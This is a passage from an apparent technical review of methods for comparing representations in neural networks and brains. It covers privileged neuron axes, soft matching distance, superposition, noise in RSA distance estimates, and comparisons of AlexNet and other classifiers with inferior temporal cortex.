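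Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning and knowledge tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a general-knowledge test correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.46 for those captions and at 0.66 for careful human descriptions. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length barely weakened the correlation (0.59), so length was not the main factor. Skill at mathematical problems showed no significant correlation with overlap. These figures pool older and newer models, so they are a weaker test than checking whether the newest models follow the original trend.

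With good captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3. This was higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained on matched pairs, but well below the roughly 0.5 that two models of the same modality reach. These sets again had only 1,024 pairs, so the result doesn't resolve the doubt about fine detail.

Herbst and colleagues also examined which directions in the response space account for the agreement. Keeping only the directions that carried 40 per cent of the variance left the overlap unchanged or slightly higher for most models. About 100 dimensions, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models, captured most of the overlap. This counts against giving all directions equal weight and supports weighting them by variance.

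Under some conditions, networks should in theory agree more closely than neighbour overlap requires. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a thing from another view of it. Its main theorem states that the representations learned from two modalities coincide up to a rotation if both modalities render the same world and the paired views in each relate the same states of that world. The paper suggests that this condition could explain why language models match vision models only partly.

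## The case for keeping individual neurons

Measures that ignore linear maps, or keep only which inputs are neighbours, disregard more than an RSM does. Other researchers think the RSM already disregards too much, because it doesn't record which neuron responds to what. They think a comparison should ignore the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary, and little else.

The view that individual neurons matter has a long history in neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that each responded to edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call this preference the cell's tuning. For a set of probe stimuli, a neuron's tuning is its column in the response matrix. Image classifiers also develop edge detectors in their first layer. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) applied a random rotation to the 64 first-layer filters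 of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Almost no edge detectors remained, yet CKA, CCA and the Procrustes distance all treat the rotated layer as identical to the original.

Researchers call a network's native axes privileged in two senses. The first is that the network depends on its axes, so it would stop working if someone rotated its responses. The second is that separately trained networks end up with the same axes. The evidence for these two claims is different, and either can be true without the other.

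### Why a ReLU layer cannot absorb a rotation

The usual defence of looser measures is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights. That is true of the layer that reads the responses, but the layer that produces them has less freedom. It first computes weighted sums of its inputs, called pre-activations, and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each neuron separately. If Z holds the pre-activations, the responses are X = ReLU(Z). New weights can turn Z into ZQ for any rotation Q, but ReLU then acts on the rotated values, and in general

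ReLU(ZQ) ≠ ReLU(Z)Q

When Q is a permutation, the two sides are equal because ReLU acts on every neuron in the same way, regardless of its position. Swapping two neurons along with their outgoing weights therefore doesn't change the network's function.

Network X illustrates the problem with rotation. Suppose its responses to A, B and C, which are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are pre-activations, and add a stimulus D with response (0, 0). ReLU leaves all four unchanged. If we rotate the pre-activations by 45 degrees and then apply ReLU, the responses become (0.71, 0.71), (0, 0.71), (0, 1.41) and (0, 0). B, C and D now lie on a straight line, though they didn't before. Linear maps keep straight lines straight, even with a bias added, so no weights in the next layer can restore the original arrangement.

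Permutations are the only orthogonal transformations that commute with ReLU. To see why, suppose Q is orthogonal and ReLU(zQ) = ReLU(z)Q for every z. Let z be the response in which neuron i has the value 1 and all others 0. Then zQ is row i of Q, so ReLU must leave this row unchanged, which means it has no negative entries. Any two different rows of Q have a dot product of 0. Since neither has negative entries, they can't both have a positive entry in the same column. There are as many rows as columns, so each row has exactly one positive entry, and that entry is 1 because the row has length 1. Q is therefore a permutation. Some other coordinatewise functions commute with slightly more transformations; tanh, for example, also commutes with sign flips.

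Khosla and Williams suggest that such functions break the symmetry between axes and may favour some over others. But two networks will not necessarily favour the same axes. Even if a network's solution cannot be rotated, many different solutions may have been possible when training began, each with its own axes.

### Soft matching distance

To find out whether tuning recurs across two networks, a researcher has to pair up their neurons. If the networks have equal width, the researcher can replace the rotation in the Procrustes distance with a permutation P and minimise ‖X − YP‖. The squared distance is a sum over the paired neurons, so finding the best P is an assignment problem. Fast algorithms can solve it without trying every permutation, of which there are more than two quintillion for only 20 neurons.

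Networks of unequal width have no one-to-one pairing. Khosla and Williams get around this by letting a neuron divide itself among several partners:

1. Treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the n stimuli.
2. Give each of the p₁ neurons in X a supply of 1/p₁, and each of the p₂ neurons in Y a demand of 1/p₂, so that both sides total 1.
3. Set the cost of moving one unit of supply from neuron i to neuron j at the squared distance between their points.
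4. Find the cheapest plan that uses up every supply and meets every demand.
5. Take the square root of the total cost.

The result is the soft matching distance. When the widths are equal, splitting never reduces this distance, which equals the one-to-one distance divided by the square root of the width. The soft matching distance is known in optimal transport as the 2-Wasserstein distance, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

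There is also a version that gives a similarity. It first centres each neuron and scales it to length 1, then looks for the plan with the highest weighted average correlation. For the two neurons of Network X and the three of Network Y, the correlations across the stimuli A, B and C are:

| | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X, neuron 1** | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **X, neuron 2** | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

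Each neuron in X has a supply of 1/2, and each neuron in Y must receive 1/3. In the best plan, neuron 2 of X sends 1/3 to its exact double in Y and its remaining 1/6 to neuron 3 of Y. Neuron 1 of X sends 1/3 to neuron 1 of Y and its remaining 1/6 to neuron 3 of Y. The score is 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5, or 0.67.

If we rotate Network X by 45 degrees, the score drops to 0.62 or 0.39, depending on the direction. CKA is 0.77 both before and after either rotation.

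A simpler method, semi-matching, pairs every neuron in one network with its best match in the other and lets several neurons share a partner. Khosla and Williams object that it gives wide networks inflated scores. They imagine two networks of three neurons that have nothing in common and a third network that contains all six of their tuning curves. Semi-matching from either small network to the large one gives a perfect score of 1, which could wrongly suggest that the small networks resemble each other. Soft matching gives 0.5, because half the large network's neurons have no counterpart in the small one.

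### Rotating the axes and leaving the RSM alone

A matching score of 0.67 is hard to interpret alone, since two networks with similar geometry will have some similar neurons by chance. Khosla and Williams therefore compare each score with what it would be if only the axes were different. They draw a random rotation Q and apply it gradually to one network, as Qᵅ, with α running from 0 to 1. A rotation in many dimensions turns separate planes by various angles, and Qᵅ turns each plane by the fraction α of its angle. The dot-product RSM is the same at every step, so any change in the score must come from the axes. If the two networks' axes were unrelated, rotated axes should on average match as well as the original ones.

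Khosla and Williams compared convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The score fell steadily as α grew, in both an early and a late layer. It also fell when they compared two different architectures, and when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The networks' axes were far from identical, but they were more closely aligned than expected by chance.

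Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to several brain systems. They found that the axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. A full version appeared in 2026 and covered vision and hearing, in both networks and sensory cortex. Khosla and colleagues also reported that the native axes keep fewer neurons active, need less wiring to downstream areas, and generalise better under biologically realistic constraints.

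In studies of cortex, the axes are usually voxels rather than single cells. Agreement between voxels can show that patches of tissue have reproducible preferences, as one would expect if neighbouring cells have similar tuning, but not that single cells match.

Keeping the axes can change which model looks most like the brain. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with fMRI responses from four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. Linear predictivity gave similar scores to every combination of network and visual pathway. Soft matching gave higher scores for the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, than for two other pathways, and within the ventral stream it scored convolutional networks above Transformers. They note that this fits what neuroscientists would have expected, but this is weak support for the measure, since nobody knows independently which network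 is closest to the ventral stream. In a case study of face and scene selectivity, *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* likewise reports that typical regression analyses do not separate aligned from misaligned tuning. Ordinary and ridge regression cannot separate them, because rotating the predictor's neurons leaves their predictions unchanged.

Axes may recur because some work better than others. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 while also pushing one layer's soft matching score with a reference network either up or down. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately than those pushed away, and the difference grew with depth. However, soft matching depends on geometry as well as on axes,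 so the experiment does not show whether the networks pushed away did worse because they lost useful axes or because they lost a useful geometry.

ReLU may not be the main cause either. Robinson (2025) found that whether a network develops specialised neurons like those in the brain depends on how it is trained and not strictly on its architecture. Robinson therefore suggests looking for explanations in learning and optimisation.

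### Twelve language models

Language models make a good test of that suggestion. Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and no ReLU-like function acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time, so the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect special axes there. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for such axes in 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were Transformers, and three were Mamba models, which have a different architecture but a similar stream.

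They used semi-matching, which pairs each unit in the target with the single language-model unit that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively. They chose the pairs on one part of the stimuli and measured the correlations on the rest. Semi-matching favours wide networks, but rotating a network doesn't change its width, so the comparison between native and rotated axes is fair. The targets were another language model, human fMRI responses to sentences, and five sets of linguistic features.

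| Target | Native axes | Random rotation | Fall | Cases with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of made-up words | – | – | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | – | – | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
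| Right against wrong category words | – | – | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how words relate to the senses | – | – | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of words' emotional tone | – | – | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that would match each target best. On held-out data, the rotated axes matched better than the native axes for every model and every target. The margin was wide for language models and linguistic features and narrower for the brain. So a model's response space contains directions that match another model's units much better than any of its own units do. They call the native axes partially canonical, meaning that they are not arbitrary but are not the best available either.

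The small gaps are good evidence that the axes are not entirely arbitrary. A fall in all 12 pairs is unlikely to be luck, though the pairs are not fully independent, because one small model, Pythia-160M, belongs to every pair. The p-value of 0.0005 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is the smallest value the test can return for 12 cases and would have been the same if every gap had been a tenth as large. A separate experiment with five sizes of Pythia, each trained from two random seeds, provides better support. The gap averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 after training.

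The effect of the axes in these figures is modest. Random rotation removes only about 8 per cent of the correlation between language models. The other 92 per cent remains even when every unit is a random mixture of all the original ones, so it must reflect geometry that the models share. The best native unit accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the variance in a target unit, and the best rotated one for roughly 6. The correlations for the brain data are tiny, but noise in the recordings lowers the native and rotated scores alike, so the proportional drop is more informative than the difference. That drop is larger than for the language models, at 17 and 27 per cent. Someone who uses an RSM to compare whole residual streams is therefore probably missing little, but someone who wants to know what individual units do, or how a brain area divides up its work, is missing more.

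The native axes have a clearer effect on linear readouts than on the matching scores. De Varda and colleagues trained linear readouts for the linguistic features and found that, in every model, the readouts concentrated their weight on fewer units in the native axes than after a random rotation. They think this could reduce interference between features, but did not test it.

The gap was close to zero before training and grew during it, so learning must produce most of it. De Varda and colleagues point to the Adam optimiser, whose updates depend on the axes. If a coordinate of the stream then receives most of its input from a few neurons in the ReLU-like part of each block, it may inherit their tuning. They also note that in vision networks and perceptual cortex, the native axes come much closer to the best rotation. Language may be different because the same units are used for grammar, meaning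 and discourse at once.

### Networks that need their axes but do not share them

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) examined both senses of privileged axes in image classifiers and reached opposite conclusions about the two.

One experiment tested whether a network depends on its axes. It started with a network that classified CIFAR-10 with 92 per cent accuracy, applied a random orthogonal matrix to the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained all the others. It then did the same to the second layer, and so on upwards. Accuracy fell considerably, more so in later layers, and by about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. This illustrates the symmetry argument. The next layer could have undone each rotation in a network without nonlinearities, but retraining could not recover the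 information that ReLU removed by acting along the wrong axes.

Brown and colleagues tested whether networks converge on the same axes by training pairs of networks from different starting weights and finding the best one-to-one pairing of neurons in each layer. The match hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At every width but the narrowest, two trained networks matched each other less well than two random, untrained ones.

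This result is compatible with the rotation test because the two experiments use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compare trained networks with rotated copies of the same networks, which have the same geometry. Brown and colleagues compare them with untrained networks, whose geometry is quite different. Untrained neurons may respond mostly to simple properties of the image, such as overall brightness, which would make close partners easy to find. Trained neurons can be harder to match than untrained ones and still match better than random mixtures of trained neurons. The 2023 result does rule out the idea that training steadily draws all networks towards one set of neurons.

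Brown and colleagues also weakened another argument for treating networks as reorderings of one another. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly, but if their neurons are first reordered to match, the average of two very wide networks can work almost as well as either. However, averages improve with width even without the reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random, so wide networks may just tolerate noise better.

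In a further experiment, the researchers copied the first blocks of one network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from new starting weights. Two frozen blocks were enough to make the later layers of the two networks match substantially better. The choice of axes therefore seems to arise partly by accident in the early layers and carry over to the later ones.

### When neurons share out more features than there are neurons

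A low matching score might also mean that two networks represent the same features but distribute them differently across neurons. Interpretability researchers often find neurons that respond to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. This is possible if few features occur at once.

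*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) works out how superposition affects neuron matching. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, one network has a neuron for each feature, and the other has neurons that mix n features equally. The best possible correlation between a pure neuron and a mixed one is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. Mixed neurons can also fail to match each other, even when both networks contain exactly the same features. If one network pairs features 1 and 2, 3 and 4 and so on, while the other pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5 and so on, then no neuron in one network shares more than one feature with any neuron in the other, and the highest correlation is 0.5.

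They checked that this happens by training tiny networks to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different random seeds arranged their shared features differently, and hardly any neuron had a counterpart in another network with a similar mixture of features. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. This re-expresses the activations using many more units, only a few of them active at a time, and each unit is meant to stand for one feature. For the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, soft-matching scores were much higher between these units than between the neurons, and with 32 neurons the score between units was close to 1. It was lower with 8 neurons, perhaps because those networks had room for few shared features.

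The same method gave mixed results on full-sized image classifiers trained from different seeds. In a vision Transformer, matching improved at both layers tested. In a convolutional network, it improved at a deep layer but got worse at an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suspect that the features at the intermediate layer were already fairly well separated and the autoencoder mainly added errors. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so the autoencoders may have constructed similar units instead of recovering shared ones. Randomly initialised autoencoders controlled for the effect of having more, sparser units.

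Superposition gives defenders of single neurons a reason to persist when matching scores are low, but it also implies that neurons are the wrong units to match. If Longon and colleagues are right, researchers should compare features instead, and a network's meaningful axes do not coincide with its neurons and may outnumber them.

### When linear agreement forces neurons to agree

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under certain conditions, networks that pass a loose test must also pass a strict one. The disagreement over invariance matters less when those conditions hold. The name refers to an idea Yamins had developed with the philosopher Rosa Cao, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so those solutions must be more alike.

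One theorem concerns the pre-activations of two networks, A and B. The networks agree weakly at a layer if an affine map that loses no information turns A's pre-activations into B's for every input. They agree strongly if each neuron in A is, up to a rescaling, a neuron in B. By the theorem, if weak agreement is exact at two adjacent layers with a ReLU in between, every neuron that A uses at the earlier layer has its own match in B.

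The proof relies on the corner in the ReLU function. As a function of A's pre-activations, the input to A's next layer consists of flat pieces that meet in a crease wherever one of A's neurons crosses zero. B's next layer has creases where B's neurons cross zero. An affine map relates the two next layers, and it cannot remove or move a crease, so the creases must be in the same places. Two neurons that cross zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so each neuron in A that makes a crease has a matching neuron in B. If B's axes were A's axes rotated by 45 degrees, its creases would run diagonally across A's, and no linear map could relate the next layers.

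A neuron makes a crease only if the inputs take it to both sides of zero and the next layer gives it some weight. Yamins and Nayebi call such a neuron used, and they define the difficulty of the task accordingly. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that architecture could solve the task to the required standard, and let d be the width of the layer in A. Then

share of A's neurons with a match ≥ m/d

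For instance, if a task required at least 400 of a layer's 512 neurons, at least 78 per cent of the layer's neurons would have a match. An easy task requires few neurons, so the guarantee is weak.

The theorem also has an approximate version, since no two real networks agree exactly. As the errors in weak agreement shrink towards zero, all the neurons that the task requires eventually match to any chosen accuracy short of perfection. The rate depends on constants that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any architecture, so we can't yet use the theorem to work out how much neuron matching to expect from a particular linear fit.

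A further theorem does not assume that adjacent layers agree. If two networks agree at their last layer, and each layer is minimal (roughly, none of its neurons is redundant), the theorem extends that agreement backward one layer at a time. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. However, training does not pick weights evenly from that space, and whether it avoids the exceptions is an open question.

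Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is probably not tiny in practice, since larger models keep getting better, which suggests that they use the extra neurons. This evidence is indirect, and they say that only experiments such as removing neurons or retraining narrower networks could settle the question. Brown and colleagues' results do not refute the theory, because a very wide network trained on small photographs in ten classes may well have many neurons that the task does not require. But until someone measures m, defenders of the theory can attribute any failure to match to an easy task or a redundant network.

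For Transformers, the theory predicts matching neurons in the ReLU-like part of each block but not in the residual stream, where it guarantees only linear agreement. De Varda and colleagues still found a slight preference for the native axes in the residual stream. The theory is consistent with the effect being small, but something else, such as the Adam optimizer, must explain why it occurs at all.

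Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot", since linear regression and neuron matching should lead to the same conclusion on hard enough tasks. Their result doesn't extend to unprocessed RSMs, even though RSA is in some ways stricter than linear regression and looser than neuron matching. Strong agreement in their sense ignores each neuron's scale and the number of copies it has, but RSMs depend on both. If Network X had a second copy of neuron 1, its squared distances AB, AC and BC would change from 2, 1 and 1 to 3, 1 and 2, although its neurons would still match those of the original and each network could predict the other perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi show that an RSM splits into a core, to which their theorem applies, and a remainder, which the task doesn't determine and which can be large enough to dominate the comparison.

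## Comparing networks with brains

An artificial network usually gives the same activations each time it receives an image, and a researcher can read all of them. A brain's response varies from one presentation to the next, and instruments record either a small sample of cells or averages over very many. Both limitations affect the measured distances between stimuli, so a brain area's RDM is an estimate that can be wrong regardless of the model it is compared with.

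### From recordings to an RDM

Researchers using electrodes count each neuron's spikes in a short window after each image and average over repetitions. Counts vary more when a neuron fires faster, so some researchers first take the square root of each count, which makes the noise more even across firing rates.

fMRI is less direct. It tracks changes in blood oxygen that last several seconds, so the responses to successive images overlap. To separate them, the researcher fits a linear model to each voxel's signal over time, with one coefficient per image. The coefficients for one image, across all the voxels in an area, form that image's row of the response matrix X. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and the part of the signal that the linear model leaves unexplained gives an estimate of it. The researcher can then use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes this noise into account.

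### Noise makes distances too large

Suppose an area has p voxels, and each measured response contains independent noise with variance σ² in every voxel. The measured difference between images i and j is δ + ε, where δ is the true difference and ε is the difference between the two noise patterns. Its squared length is, on average,

‖δ‖² + 2pσ²

Noise inflates the squared distance measured between two images' brain responses, because both images contribute noise in every voxel and squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. With 100 voxels and a noise variance of σ² = 1 in each, two images that evoke identical responses have an expected squared distance of 200. If the true squared distance is 20, the expected measurement is 220.

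If noise inflates every squared distance by the same amount, it doesn't affect the Pearson and Spearman correlations between RDMs, though it does affect their cosine similarity. But the inflation often differs between pairs. If the noise in the responses to two images has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the images appeared close together in the scan, the inflation is 100 instead of 200. A pair with a true squared distance of 100 is then measured at 200, while a pair with uncorrelated noise and a true squared distance of 20 is measured at 220. The first pair looks closer, although it is actually farther apart.

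Correlation distances have a different problem, because noise pulls the correlation between two patterns towards 0. An image that hardly drives the brain area therefore looks quite dissimilar to every other image, with 1 − r close to 1.

Cross-validated distances remove the bias by using two independent measurements of the same images, such as separate scanning runs. Instead of multiplying a measured difference by itself, the researcher takes its dot product with the difference from the other run:

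(δ + ε₁) · (δ + ε₂) = ‖δ‖² + δ · ε₂ + ε₁ · δ + ε₁ · ε₂

The noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the terms containing noise average to zero in the cross-validated distance, leaving the true squared distance. For example, two images might have identical true responses in two voxels, but noise makes their measured responses differ by (0.5, −0.3) in run 1 and (−0.2, 0.4) in run 2. The ordinary squared distances are 0.34 and 0.20. The cross-validated distance, which multiplies the two runs' differences in each voxel and adds the products, is −0.10 − 0.12 = −0.22.

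The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or "crossnobis", requires repeated measurements of every image. Its estimates can fall below 0, the smallest possible true distance. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that the estimates scatter symmetrically around 0 when the true distance is 0. Replacing the negative ones with zeros would therefore bring back the bias that cross-validation removes.

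### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of a brain area would not correlate perfectly with a noisy RDM. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) presents software that estimates upper and lower bounds on the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, the researcher correlates each person's RDM with the average over everyone, including that person. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes part of that person's noise. For the lower bound, the researcher leaves that person out of the average. This underestimates the ceiling because the average of the others is still noisy.

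For example, suppose that half the variance in each person's RDM is a pattern common to everyone and half is noise. A model that matched the common pattern exactly would have a correlation of 0.71 with each person's RDM. With four people, the expected lower and upper bounds of the noise ceiling are 0.61 and 0.79. With 24 people, they are 0.69 and 0.72. A model that reaches the lower bound in a small study may still be missing part of the common pattern. The calculation also counts real differences between people as noise, so the ceiling applies only to what they have in common.

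### Voxels average their neurons

Cross-validation cannot correct for the way each voxel averages the responses of its neurons. If X holds the neurons' responses, the voxel responses are XM, where each column of M contains one voxel's weights on the neurons. The RSM becomes XMMᵀXᵀ. Since MMᵀ is generally not the identity, the voxels' geometry is not just a rotation of the neurons'.

Averaging neurons into a voxel can erase differences between stimuli. Network X's two neurons respond to stimuli A, B and C with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A voxel that averages both neurons responds with 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The neurons' responses to A and B were the furthest apart, but the voxel's responses to them are identical.

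*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) acknowledges that RSA assumes the measurements preserve the geometry of the neurons' responses. It notes that this would hold to high precision if the measurements sampled random directions in the neurons' response space. For example, giving each neuron a random weight of +1 or −1 and summing the weighted responses preserves squared distances on average. If the responses to A and B differ by (1, −1) across two neurons, the four possible pairs of signs turn that difference into 0, 2, −2 and 0. The squares average 2, which is the original squared distance.

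A voxel's weights are not random in this way, because its signal averages the activity of neighbouring cells. Averaging preserves a preference that all the cells share, but if 10,000 cells have unrelated preferences, it shrinks the standard deviation of that part of the signal a hundredfold. fMRI therefore exaggerates distinctions that the cortex lays out in patches relative to those that vary from cell to cell. This stretches the response space, which changes the RDM, so a model that captured every neuron correctly could still fail to match the voxels.

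One way to account for the averaging within voxels is to pool nearby units in the model before computing its RDM. The right pool size is unknown, so researchers have to fit it to the data, and the methods of Schütt and colleagues allow for such fitted parameters. Another way is to subtract each response's mean across voxels, because the averaging within voxels makes that mean too prominent. Pearson correlation across voxels does this automatically, so its dependence on the native axes is less of a defect here than in artificial networks. However, the subtraction also removes any real difference in overall activity.

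### The same objects in two species

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) used RDMs to compare the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys and humans. IT is a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. The monkey data were recordings from 674 single neurons in two animals, and the human data were fMRI measurements from four people, with 316 voxels per person. Both species had seen the same 92 photographs of isolated objects, but no neuron had a counterpart among the voxels, so the comparison would have been very hard without RDMs.

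"Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey" used 1 − r as the dissimilarity and averaged the human RDMs over people and sessions. The 4,186 dissimilarities correlated at 0.49 between humans and monkeys. In both species, the responses formed an animate and an inanimate cluster, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies among the animate objects.

Two shared categories could produce a substantial correlation even if everything within them were different, so they also correlated the dissimilarities within categories:

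| Pairs of images | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of humans | 0.66 |
| Both of other animals | 0.35 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

The finer structure also matches between human and monkey IT, though much less well for inanimate objects and not detectably for faces. The result for faces could reflect a real difference, since human IT separated human faces more strongly than monkey IT did. But each set of faces had only 12 images, or 66 pairs, which may have been too few to show a match. The species agreed least on an aubergine and the back of a head, the only two images that the human participants had described as ambiguous.

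The categories were not simply inherited from earlier processing. In human IT, pairs that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary were on average 36 percentile points more dissimilar than pairs on the same side. In early visual cortex the gap was about 5 points. Simple image measures, such as colour and silhouette, did not produce the clusters either. (Images in one category can still share other properties that create a match, as Dujmovic et al. (2024) demonstrate in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*.)

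A correlation of 0.49 between the monkey and human RDMs means that one accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the other. The rest combines noise, the difference between cells and voxels, and differences between monkeys and people. This experiment cannot separate these, so it is hard to say how similar the two species' representations are.

### Computer-vision models and the same cortex

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used these monkey and human data to test 37 model representations. Most came from older computer vision and neuroscience, with hand-designed features or little training on labelled images. Eight were the layers of AlexNet, which was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The study compared RDMs by Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation. It is the share of pairs of dissimilarities that two RDMs put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its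 values tend to be lower than Pearson correlations, so they are not comparable with the 0.49 above.

| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| HMAX, a model of the visual pathway (all stages) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AlexNet's layers and three category readouts, reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

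The noise ceiling for human IT ran from 0.26 to 0.48. The study included only two monkeys, too few to estimate a ceiling for monkey IT. AlexNet's match to IT rose through the layers and came close to the ceiling without reaching it. It fell short mainly because it separated the categories less sharply than IT does. The older models tended to group human faces, which looked alike in these photographs, but did not put animal faces in the same cluster.

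Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte altered the model in two ways to get from 0.24 to 0.38. First, they used 884 other images to train three linear classifiers on layer 7, which separated animate from inanimate objects, faces from non-faces, and bodies from non-bodies. They called this remixing, because each classifier's output is a new weighted sum of the old features. Then they weighted each of the eight layers and three classifier outputs separately to fit the human RDM. They fitted the weights on 88 images at a time and predicted the dissimilarities of the eight left out.

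The same treatment did not help the 27 older models, whose score fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.13. Reweighting therefore does not make every model fit, and AlexNet's improvement is evidence that its features contain distinctions that IT emphasises. The improvement doesn't show that AlexNet itself emphasises them, because the researchers chose the three readouts to supply categories they already knew were prominent in IT. They also fitted and tested the weights on the same four people, but overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the score was also high for monkey IT, which was not used in the fitting.

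### Reweighting gives up pure rotation invariance

The arithmetic of reweighting is simple because squared distances add up over features. If feature k has weight wₖ, the squared distance between stimuli i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ² (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

The reweighted RDM is therefore a weighted sum of the individual features' RDMs, with non-negative weights. In Network X, neuron 1 contributes squared distances of (1, 0, 1) for AB, AC and BC, and neuron 2 contributes (1, 1, 0). If a brain area has squared distances of (5, 1, 4), the unweighted sum (2, 1, 1) correlates with them at 0.69. Doubling neuron 1's responses quadruples its contribution, so the sum becomes (5, 1, 4) and the correlation rises to 1.

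Giving each neuron its own weight makes the comparison ignore stretches along the native axes, which an ordinary RDM comparison does not. However, the score can then depend on the axes, so the comparison no longer ignores rotations. In the copy of Network X rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons contribute equally to AC and BC, so no choice of weights can produce 1 and 4. Remixing the neurons without restrictions makes the comparison ignore both stretches and rotations, along with every other invertible linear map.

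As in linear predictivity, only the model gets this freedom, while the brain's RDM stays as it is.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, use an example to justify reweighting a network's features. Two networks could both have detectors for edges at every angle, but one has equal numbers for each angle while the other, because of a quirk of its training, has mostly detectors for one angle. They have the same features in different proportions, so they make very different predictions about which stimuli are similar. Whether this difference should count against a network depends on the research question. A test of whether visual experience explains the proportions of features in the brain should use the network without reweighting, while a study of how complex a brain area's features are should allow it.

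### Nine networks that predict IT equally well

Storrs and colleagues applied reweighting to nine image classifiers with 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million parameters. They compared the classifiers with fMRI data from 24 people who had seen 62 images of faces, objects and places, using crossnobis distances for the brain data.

Within each layer, they weighted 100 principal components, the directions in which the responses to 3,020 separate photographs varied most. Rotating the responses rotates these directions too, so the method does not depend on the native axes. They then weighted the layers and tested each fitted network on images and people not used in the fitting.

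Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Fitting the weights improved the match by 124 per cent. After training and fitting, all nine architectures performed equally well. The same networks also predicted the primary visual cortex (V1), where the fit gave more weight to early layers.

Storrs and colleagues conclude that the architectures' shared structure, a deep series of local nonlinear filters, matters more than their differences. That is plausible, but flexible fitting can also hide differences that matter. If two networks have the same features in different proportions, reweighting removes the difference between them. The large effect of fitting also implies that learning to classify photographs did not give the networks features in the same proportions as IT. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks* is therefore more useful for predicting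 IT than for choosing between theories of it. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) similarly distinguishes brain–computer interfaces, which benefit from accurate prediction whatever the mechanism, from basic research, which often assumes that the more predictive network is the better account of the mechanism.

### Larger datasets of scenes and videos

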